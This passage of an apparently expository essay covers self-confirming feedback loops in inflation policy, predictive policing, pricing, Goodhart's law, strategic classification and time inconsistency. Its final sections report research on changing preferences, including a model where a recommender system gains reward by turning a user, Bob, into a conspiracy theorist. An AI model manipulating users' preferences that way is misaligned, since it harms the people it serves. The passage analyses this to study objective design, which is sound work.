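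The government can escape if it gives more weight to recent data, as it might if it suspected that the economy was changing. Suppose a run of chance shocks makes the slope look like −0.5 instead of −1. The line through the current averages becomes 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation, and the best choice on it is 3 percent inflation. As people get used to 3 percent, unemployment stays at 5 percent. The records now show the same unemployment at 5 percent inflation and at 3 percent, so the apparent trade-off weakens further and the government cuts inflation again.

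In a simulation of 1,000 periods, inflation started near 5 percent, dropped almost to zero, stayed there for a long time, and crept back up before falling again. It crept back up because surprise inflation still lowers unemployment, and the government eventually rediscovered this and tried to use it. The escapes from high inflation depend on the government giving less weight to older data. According to QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a lecture with code for the model, a government that gives equal weight to all past data stays near the high-inflation equilibrium.

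The account is much less secure as history. Sargent and Söderström concede that both versions they estimated fit actual inflation badly, with predictions that were too low for a long stretch of the 1970s. They hope their story is wrong, since it implies that high inflation will return. Ellison and Yates (2007), in *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, object that the account gives little guidance on why the escape came in the 1980s, cannot explain why inflation became steadier as well as lower, and leaves out the reform of monetary institutions. They can explain the steadiness by adding shocks that the central bank sees and tries to offset with inflation, which it stops doing once it no longer believes in the trade-off.

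Forder (2014), in *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, raises a more basic objection to the model's premise, finding scarcely any sign in the economic literature of the time or in policymaking that belief in a trade-off between inflation and unemployment promoted inflationary policy. If Forder is right, the model describes a trap that a government could fall into, but the American government did not fall into it this way. A good fit to the data also does not establish which trap it was. *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* presents a rival model and reports that it fits the post-war record remarkably well, but in this model the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. High inflation is a temporary departure that occurs when policymakers underestimate both how persistent inflation is and how much unemployment the economy needs to keep inflation steady.

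Sargent and Noah Williams applied the idea again in 2025 to the Federal Reserve's slow response to post-pandemic inflation. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* explains that decades of firm policy had made inflation fade quickly after each shock. In the underlying model, the measured persistence of inflation falls from nearly 1 to about one-half as the central bank responds more strongly to inflation. A bank that doesn't recognise that its own policy keeps persistence low will think it safe to wait. The Kansas City Fed gives some evidence that policy did become less firm. For each percentage point of extra expected inflation, financial markets expected interest rates to rise by 1.9 points in 2017–19, but by only 1.1 points in 2020–22.

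QuantEcon's simulated central bank recommends interest rates that track the actual ones closely from 1991 to 2025, with a correlation of 0.95. This is weaker support than it looks, because the simulated bank starts each quarter from the previous quarter's actual rate and is designed to avoid large changes, so its recommendations could hardly stray far. The simulation also switches off learning in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data are so extreme, and this makes a slow response more likely. QuantEcon notes that the cause may instead have been government spending and borrowing.

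### Patrols and crime records

Police records can confirm a wrong model much as the airline's sales did, because officers find crimes only where they patrol. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crimes will occur, to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But the recorded offences were concentrated in a few poorer and mostly non-white areas, and the algorithm recommended patrolling those areas again. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would increase recorded crime by 20 percent wherever they went, the algorithm's predictions for these areas rose further.

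*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models the process as an urn of coloured balls. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose a patrol would find a crime on 30 percent of days in area A and on 20 percent of days in area B. A reasonable division of patrols might be 60 to 40, but if A has 60 percent of the balls, it gains an average of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 balls a day, while B gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A gets 69 percent of the new balls, so its share of the urn grows and in the long run approaches 100 percent. If the areas had equal crime rates, the patrols would settle at a division that depended on the starting balls and on luck.

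The proposed correction makes a discovery count for less where the police were more likely to be looking. A crime that officers find in A adds a ball for A only with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and a crime they find in B adds one for B with a probability equal to A's share. If A's share is p, A gains 0.3p(1 − p) balls a day on average and B gains 0.2p(1 − p). The ratio is 3 to 2 whatever p is, so the urn moves towards 60 to 40. Including crimes that residents report weakens the runaway effect but, in the model, doesn't remove it without the correction. To use the correction, a force has to know how likely each patrol was, and the correction cannot help an area that is never patrolled.

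Field evidence on the loop is limited. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly, which is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts did. The trial is weaker evidence on whether a runaway loop occurs, because the analysts also worked from police records and the trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report. Drug offences, the subject of the Oakland simulation, mostly enter the records when officers go looking for them.

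Relying on victims' reports may not be enough either. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, built a simulation from survey data on Bogotá. The system could miss high-crime places where victims reported a smaller share of crimes.

### Acting in order to learn

A controller can escape these traps by deliberately trying actions that its current model predicts will do worse. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem as dual control. A controller that doesn't fully understand a system has to direct it and investigate it with the same actions. The two aims conflict, because holding a system steady reveals little about how it responds. In principle, one can calculate the best compromise by treating the controller's uncertainty as part of the system's state, so that reducing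 it counts as a benefit of an action. The calculation is too large for all but very simple problems, so practical methods usually add some experimentation to an ordinary policy.

Research on pricing shows how a seller can keep charging the wrong price without the sales data revealing it. Suppose a shop's daily sales at price p are either 130 − 8p or 70 − 2p, and the owner thinks the two equally likely. Average sales are then 100 − 5p, and expected revenue is highest at a price of 10. Both formulas give 50 sales at that price, so the owner can charge 10 for years without learning which is correct. The shop earns 500 a day, but it could earn about 528 by charging 8.13 if the first formula is correct, or 612.5 by charging 17.5 if the second is.

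Economists call this incomplete learning. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2012) studies a seller who updates beliefs correctly after every sale but always charges the price that looks best for the next customer. It shows that such a seller can drift to an uninformative price and stay there. If the seller instead keeps a minimum distance from that price, the total expected loss relative to a seller who knew the right formula from the start stays below a fixed limit, however long the selling goes on.

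In the shop, a trial price of 12 would produce 34 sales a day under one formula and 46 under the other. Expected revenue at that price is 480 a day, so each day of the trial costs 20. If daily sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 12, the average over 16 days has a standard error of 3, which is small enough to distinguish 34 from 46 fairly reliably. The 16-day trial costs 320. Knowing the right formula is worth about 70 a day on average, so the shop recovers that cost within five days after the trial.

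A more cautious trial at 11 would cost 5 a day, but the two formulas would differ by 6 sales instead of 12. Reaching the same reliability would take 64 days, for a total cost of 320 again, so in this example smaller experiments spread the cost over more days without reducing it.

The loss is larger when the demand curve could be any straight line rather than one of two known curves. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, showed that the total loss must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of sales periods, and that well-designed experimentation comes close to this limit. At that rate, a seller with 100 times as many periods loses ten times as much in total, but a tenth as much per period. A seller who cares mainly about the near future may reasonably decide not to experiment. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who discounts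 future profits can settle permanently on the worse of two prices, even if they weigh the value of information perfectly.

An experiment that is too small can also strengthen the wrong belief. If the airline at the bottom of its spiral protects 10 seats as a test, 90 cheap seats remain, enough for all 90 travellers. It therefore sells nothing at full fare, and its belief seems correct. Fudenberg and Levine give a similar case with two countries that grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, and monopolies appear essential. The experiment has to change both countries at once, because if both stopped, the investor would stay in both, and each country's total welfare, including the investor's profit, would rise from a little over 3 to 4.

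The wrong model also makes testing it look more harmful than it is. Judging by its records, the airline would expect a flight with no cheap seats to earn nothing, so the test appears to cost 18,000, when it would bring in an extra 6,000. Sargent's government likewise expects a trial of zero inflation to raise unemployment to 10 percent. It has some reason to hesitate even if it doubts the model, because unemployment really would rise to 10 percent until people stopped expecting 5 percent inflation. A shop can vary its prices every week and lose little, but a central bank has only one economy to experiment on, and its experiment would put people out of work.

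## When people adapt to the rule applied to them

The airline's passengers bought cheap tickets because plenty were on sale, and they didn't need to know how the airline had set the number. But people who know or can guess the rule that decides their loan, grade or pay can work out which changes in their behaviour it rewards, and whether those changes are worth the effort.

### Measures that become targets

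In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart helped the Bank of England estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank argued that it could give up its direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates instead, and in 1971 it did. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his equation broke down within a couple of years. He blames much of this on the change of regime. Banks that were free to compete offered such high interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The official measure of broad money still counted the same kinds of deposit, but some of that money was now there for reasons that had little to do with spending.

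Equations of this kind failed in most developed countries in the early 1970s, and they almost always failed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide. Goodhart joked about this at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that any "observed statistical regularity", his own equation included, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). *Goodhart's law* (2018) credits Strathern with the better-known 1997 restatement, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

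A measure can also work poorly as a target even when nobody reacts to it. The top scorers in a noisy test owe part of their scores to luck, so they will be less able on average than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a separate variant of Goodhart's law.

Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, states two laws about social statistics. The more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. His evidence, which he admits is mostly anecdotal, includes police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve.

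Suppose a police force solves 20 of 100 burglaries. If officers leave 20 unsolved complaints out of the records, the clearance rate rises from 20 to 25 percent. If a burglar they have caught then confesses to ten more in return for a lighter sentence, the rate reaches 37.5 percent. The formula hasn't changed, but it now partly measures record-keeping and plea bargaining. The second practice also corrupts justice, because the burglars who confess to the most burglaries get the lightest sentences. Campbell cites fieldwork suggesting that many of them confessed to burglaries they had not committed.

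Campbell thought that using several imperfect indicators together would help, though he noted that others doubted it. Soviet planners had tried several in turn. Nail factories made the largest nails when planners judged their output by weight and the smallest when planners judged it by number.

### Strategic classification

A cut-off gives people just below it the strongest reason to react. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses this as a game. It opens with the example that children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon fill their attics with unread books.

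In the game, a player called the Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player, the Contestant, sees the rule and may change their features at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the Contestant's original features. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, a difference of 2, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

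Suppose ten applicants start with scores of 35, 45, 50, 55, 58, 62, 70, 75, 85 and 90, and only those above 60 are qualified. Coaching raises scores but not ability, and costs 0.1 per point. Applicants will buy the points they need if they need fewer than 20.

| Cut-off | Who buys points | Accepted | Unqualified among them | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45, 50, 55, 58 | 9 | 4 | 3.2 |
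| 70 | 55, 58, 62 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 62, 70, 75 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |

A Jury that knows the cost of coaching can thus recover perfect accuracy by setting the cut-off 20 points too high. But three qualified applicants must then pay for coaching that does them no good. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues objected that a rule that resists gaming burdens the people it is meant to accept.

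The correction also depends on everyone facing the same cost. Suppose the applicant with 45 comes from a rich family and pays only 0.05 per point, while the applicant with 62 pays 0.2. At a cut-off of 80, the first gets in by spending 1.75, but the second would have to spend 3.6 and so stays out. The Jury would need a cut-off of at least 85 to exclude the first and one below 72 to admit the second, so no cut-off gets both right. Unequal costs can also help the Jury if qualified applicants find it easier to raise their scores than unqualified ones do.

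The best rule can be hard to compute when it uses many features instead of one score. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, every position has a price and moving up costs the difference, as when a family with 50 books buys another 50. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. They had to model the spammers' costs, so this is weaker evidence than a trial against real spammers would be.

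### Rewarding improvement

Coaching in this example changes only the score, while studying can also change the ability behind it, and a school would be glad to see applicants study. But one rule may reward both coaching and studying. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, in which contractors taught disadvantaged children and earned more the more the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

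In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) worked out when a rule can favour real effort. Suppose a course grade combines an exam mark and a homework mark. An hour of studying raises both by 2 points. An hour spent memorising old exam papers raises the exam mark by 3, and an hour spent copying raises the homework mark by 3. If the exam has weight w and homework has weight 1 − w, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, an hour of memorising adds 3w, and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying raises the grade most when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, so equal weights favour studying, but a grade based only on the exam favours memorising.

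If memorising and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weights would get students to study. Half an hour of each would raise both marks by 2.5, more than an hour of studying would. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either, as long as a higher mark never lowers the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, such a formula can induce people to spend their effort in a certain way only if no other way produces marks at least as good with less effort. If any such formula works, a weighted sum does too. Otherwise, the teacher needs a different kind of evidence, such as an oral exam.

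A single target may also be out of reach for the people who most need to improve. If everyone can raise their skill by at most two levels, a target of level 7 gives no incentive to anyone below level 5. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes work by Ahmadi and colleagues on choosing several target levels so that people who can make only a limited effort improve as much as they can. Targets at levels 3, 5 and 7 would give people at levels 1, 3 and 5 each a target within reach.

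Repeated tests may also favour improvement, since a skill can last while a trick may take new effort each time. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve as they pass through a series of classifiers. In its simulations, people who never gamed did better than those who mixed the two strategies at random.

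All of this assumes that the designer knows which activities improve the outcome. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a rule to reward improvement always requires solving a causal inference problem. Having books at home is correlated with good results at school whether or not buying books helps, so past data can again mislead a school that is deciding which behaviour to reward.

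### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that set their credit limit based on how they use their phones. Lenders usually keep these rules secret, but people can discover them. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe this case in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They also report an experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi, in which they tried to write a rule that would still work after it was made public.

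Their app recorded phone use and paid people each week. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid randomly chosen people for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how hard that behaviour was to change. The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, which implies that a typical person changes it by the payment per action divided by a cost parameter.

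They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule fitted to normal behaviour, and others faced a robust rule that allowed for how people were expected to react. The table gives both rules for high earners, in US cents per action, and the change that the formula implies for a typical person.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Standard rule | Implied change | Robust rule | Implied change |
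|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +1.3 | +0.542 | +1.1 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on texts sent, which are easy to change, and nearly as much as before on calls. The damage comes from differences in how people respond. If everyone sent exactly 11 fewer texts, the rule could add 11 back to each person's count. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

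The next table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics that the researchers tried to predict.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23 percent compared with keeping it secret. Disclosing the robust rule instead raised the error by 9.3 percent over the same baseline. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points. Secrecy did confuse participants. Their average response went in the rewarded direction for only 38.5 percent of the behaviours when they had to guess the rule, compared with 75.4 percent when they could see it.

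The standard rule's error after disclosure was also lower than the 7.78 that the researchers' model predicted, so people gamed the rule less successfully than expected. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. Ignoring such a weak predictor raises the typical error by about 1.5 percent, so paying everyone the same amount might have been more accurate than either disclosed rule. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for gaming helps, but not that phone data were worth using here.

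The usual alternative is to retrain the rule after people adapt to it. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly this can fail. Each retrained rule looked accurate on the latest data, then failed once people responded to it. The squared error of the retrained rules alternated between roughly 1,500 and 4,200, while the robust rule's was about 7.

### The Lucas critique

Governments meet the same problem when they use past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the equations economists fit to past data summarise decisions people made under the policies of the time. People who expect a different policy will decide differently, so a new policy will change the equations used to predict its effects.

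How much of a tax cut people spend depends on whether they expect it to last. Suppose households spread any windfall evenly over ten years, so a single rebate of 1,000 raises their spending by 100 a year. An economist who has seen only such rebates will conclude that people spend a tenth of a tax cut in the year they receive it. If the government then cuts taxes by 1,000 every year and people believe the cut is permanent, they can spend an extra 1,000 a year, ten times the economist's forecast.

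The critique explains many of the failures that Goodhart had noticed, but his law also covers the incentives of officials. *Goodhart's law* points out that officials who have set a target may overlook manipulation by others so that they can announce a success.

Lucas's remedy was to model the things that policy does not change, such as what people want and what firms can produce, and to derive behaviour from those. This helps only if the theory of behaviour is right.

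Economists dispute how much the critique matters in practice. One test is to find a period when policy changed and check whether the fitted equations changed with it. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the articles that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence of this kind in his favour. Jesper Lindé (2001) replied in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* by simulating an economy in which the critique was true and important. The standard test usually failed to detect it in samples as short as those economists have. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered another explanation, that past changes in American monetary policy were too small to shift the equations much. If so, the old equations may serve for modest adjustments but are a poor guide to a radically new policy. Estimates of feedback from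 a lender's old scores were likewise safest close to the current model.

### Predicting the effects of a new rule

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) found a way to answer the critique with less theory, in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* Their method needs several kinds of policy shocks, which are policy changes that were not a response to the state of the economy. These include news today about future policy.

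Suppose that after a rise in oil prices the central bank follows its usual rule. Interest rates go up by 1 point this year and 0.5 next year, and inflation goes up by 2.5 points and then 1.4. What would have happened if the bank's rule had been to raise interest rates by as much as inflation rises? Past shocks give two more pieces of evidence.

| | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
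|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price rise, usual rule | +1 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Surprise rate rise this year | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| News of a rate rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| First row + second row + half the third | +2 | +1 | +2.0 | +1.0 |

In the last row, interest rates rise by exactly as much as inflation in both years, so this is the outcome under the new rule. The news shock matters because people who know the new rule will already expect next year's rate increase. That expectation lowers inflation this year by 0.1 points, an effect that an analyst who used only surprise shocks would miss.

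The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that effects are linear, so doubling a shock doubles its effect, and the effects of different shocks can be added together. The second is that people care only about current and expected interest rates, not about the rule that produces them. This second assumption fails if a new rule changes how people interpret what they see. For example, they might read a price rise as a sign of general inflation under one rule and of scarcity under another. The method also needs a shock for each horizon over which the rules differ. Economists have usually measured only a few such shocks, so they can often only approximate the new rule.

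### Why the best policy may not last

Correctly predicting how people will respond may not be enough to get the outcome you want. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it will not build flood defences. But if people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build. The original plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan in advance but the government will want to abandon it later.

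Monetary policy can have the same structure. Suppose a central bank has

loss = inflation² + (inflation − expected inflation − 2)².

The government in Sargent's model had the same loss with 5 in place of 2. Inflation does harm, but surprise inflation reduces unemployment. For any given expectation, the best choice is halfway between expected inflation and 2: 

inflation = (expected inflation + 2) / 2.

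Suppose the bank re-optimises each period, and people expect whatever inflation was last time, starting from zero.

| Period | Expected inflation | Inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 7.0 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A bank that promised zero inflation and kept its promise would have a loss of 4 every period. The first surprise cuts the loss to 2, but by the third period the bank's total loss is higher than if it had kept its promise.

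Once people expect the inflation rate the bank chooses, the loss is inflation² + 4, which is lowest at zero. Zero is therefore the performative optimum, but it is not stable, because when people expect zero, the bank can lower its loss by choosing 1. The only stable point is 2, where the bank no longer gains by surprising people.

If expectations followed last period's inflation, the bank could avoid most of the loss by planning ahead. A bank that weighted each period nine-tenths as heavily as the one before would settle at 0.2 percent inflation. Kydland and Prescott's problem is harder because their public looks forward. People who know the bank's loss can see that it will choose 1 percent if they expect zero, and that the only expectation that will come true is 2 percent. They therefore expect 2 percent from the start, and the bank doesn't get even the first good period.

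Reputation can help the bank keep its promises. Suppose a single broken promise would lead people to expect 2 percent forever. The bank would then gain 2 once by breaking its promise and lose 4 in every later period, so it would keep its word if it gave each period more than a third of the weight of the one before. A government about to lose an election might give later periods less weight than that and break its promise.

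The admissions office with a cut-off of 80 might also be tempted to lower it to 60, but four unqualified applicants would then get in the next year. The lower cut-off would look kinder and make no mistakes on the latest data, because nobody has a final score between 58 and 80 after the applicants have bought their points. Björkegren and colleagues likewise warn that a standard rule fitted to data from their robust rule may drift away from the robust rule.

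### What commitment costs

A fixed promise prevents the bank from responding to events. Suppose the 2 in the loss becomes 2 + s, where s is a shock that the bank sees only after people have formed their expectations. The shock is equally likely to be positive or negative. The bank can always choose zero inflation, choose the best inflation rate case by case, or follow a flexible rule of setting inflation to s/2, which averages zero.

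| Policy | Average loss, s = ±2 | Average loss, s = ±4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 8 | 20 |
| Case by case | 10 | 16 |
| Flexible rule | 6 | 12 |

The fixed promise does better than case-by-case choice when shocks are small and worse when they are large. The flexible rule is best in both columns, but it works only if people can check s. Otherwise the bank can claim a large shock whenever it wants to create surprise inflation, and the public will stop believing the rule.

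As a compromise, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does and letting them make the decisions. In the example with shocks of ±2, a banker who gave inflation three times the normal weight would choose inflation of 0.67 percent on average and still respond to shocks. Society's average loss would be about 6.9, lower than under either a fixed rule of zero inflation or ordinary case-by-case choice.

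Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that central bankers do not try to push unemployment below the level they can sustain. In the example, that means replacing the 2 with 0. The best choice when people expect zero inflation is then zero, so the bank has no reason to break a promise of zero inflation. Giving up the lower unemployment goal works for a central bank because it could never reach that goal for long. A similar change would not help on the flood plain, where the government's wish to protect people who already live there is reasonable.

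## Choosing an objective when preferences change

The central bank in the previous section struggled to keep its promises, but surprises didn't change how much it disliked inflation and unemployment. A person's values, by contrast, can change with a new job, a child or a daily feed of recommended videos, and anyone optimising on that person's behalf then has to decide which values to use.

### Three kinds of change

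Suppose a woman who used to click on football articles at a news site now clicks on cycling. She may always have liked reading about tactics and discovered that cycling has plenty of them. She may have taken up cycling with a friend and come to care about it. Or the site may have filled her page with cycling because cycling fans click more. The site's records could look the same in all three cases.

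If a site's user has only learned something, her new clicks are better evidence of what she wanted all along, and the site should follow them. If she has come to want something else, there is no mistake to correct, though she may regret commitments she made under her old values. If the site made her want something else, it has changed the preferences used to measure its success, and following her new preferences rewards it for changing them.

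Real changes often mix these. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, mention their earlier finding that students' educational preferences can rest on mistaken folk theories and change once someone corrects the mistake. But a system that can correct beliefs can also distort them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a designer who models beliefs separately must still choose an objective that does not reward deception. They add that methods for learning preferences from behaviour also pick up moods, biases and appetite. For example, someone who still likes breakfast may refuse a second one because they are full.

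In principle, we can distinguish the woman who took up cycling from the woman whose page the site filled by asking whether each change would have happened without the site. Answering that question takes the same kinds of comparison as measuring any other feedback. Even clear evidence that the site caused a change would not show that the influence was wrong, since a good teacher changes pupils' interests on purpose.

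### Choosing for one's future selves

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem through personal decisions. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) and L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deal with choices that may change the values of the person who makes them, such as whether to become a parent. Someone without children may prefer an evening with friends to an evening with a child, and know that becoming a parent would probably reverse that preference.

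*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) retells a starker case that Derek Parfit gave in 1984. A young socialist Russian count signs a document that will give the land he inherits to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, so Parfit concludes that the older man is in some important sense a different person from the younger one.

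Pettigrew builds a theory of choice on this idea. A person is a collective of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides on behalf of them all. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities these selves give it. Beliefs don't need averaging, because sensible present beliefs already take account of past evidence.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now. But research on police trainees suggests that the training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like the work.

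| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the future self has weight w, police work is worth 2(1 − w) + 18w. This exceeds 6 when w is above 1/4. With equal weights, police work wins by 7.3 to 6.

Equal weights have an ugly consequence, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose the same numbers describe someone in an oppressive society. She can campaign for modest reforms, worth 6 to each of her selves, or learn to like the oppression, worth 2 to her now and 18 once she has changed. Under equal weights, she should learn to like it. The philosopher Jon Elster had a related worry about what he called adaptive preferences, such as that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

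Pettigrew's answer is to give more weight to selves whose values resemble the present ones, and perhaps none to selves with values nobody should hold. This blocks the worst cases, but it also makes it harder to choose to become better. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, brings this out with a pair of examples. Fernando can make a binding choice now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, and would like to, but he expects that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda has the same values in the opposite order. Favouring present values tells Fernando to give and Fernanda to buy portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her future values because they are morally better. The theory allows that, but it allows almost any other weights too, so it offers little guidance on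 what to do. (She doubts that any decision theory could do much better.)

Two further objections concern the numbers. First, L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss argue that people cannot adequately predict how an experience unlike any they have had would change their outlook. Second, comparing Aneri's 18 with her 6 assumes that her different selves use the same scale. If the future self's 18 should count as 9, equal weights give police work 4.3 and she should choose conservation.

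Whether a person will be glad of a choice afterwards is not a reliable objective, as Pettigrew shows with two pills that change a diner's tastes. Suppose that the diner rates lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 10 after pill A, but sorbet at −10 and ice cream at −8 after pill B. The diner must choose between pill A followed by sorbet and pill B followed by ice cream. A diner who chooses pill B will be glad to have ice cream instead of sorbet, and one who chooses pill A will wish the sorbet were ice cream. Yet the diner would enjoy the sorbet after pill A and find the ice cream horrible after pill B. The diner's gladness or regret is based on comparing the two desserts under one set of tastes, but the choice was also between two sets of tastes.

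### A decision process with a changing reward

Now suppose a system makes choices for someone over many steps. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind. An action can change the environment, θ, or both.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions.

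| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's altered preferences | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has when the step begins. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob initially hates it, and every later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing totals 10H.

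| Steps | Constant exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Exposure becomes worthwhile once the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under a system that does nothing. The definition applies even if the designer did not intend the influence or it is only a side effect.

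Over ten steps, constant exposure is worth −1,000 by Bob's original preferences and +1,000 by his altered ones. Doing nothing is worth +100 by his original preferences and −1,000 by his altered ones. No policy is best by both, so the designer has to decide which preferences to use.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing an objective when preferences change. The last column gives the best policy over three or more steps when Bob starts with his original views.

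| Objective | What it maximises | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step's reward by the preferences held at that step | Exposure |
| Final | All rewards by the preferences held at the end | Exposure |
| Initial | All rewards by the preferences held at the start | Nothing |
| Natural-shift | Each step's reward by the preferences he would have had without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained | The real-time total, using only policies that leave his preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Nothing |
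| Myopic | The current step's reward only, by current preferences | Nothing |
| Privileged | All rewards by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| Unanimous | Policies that every possible self rates at least as high as doing nothing, leaving out any that another such policy improves on for one self at no cost to the rest | Nothing |

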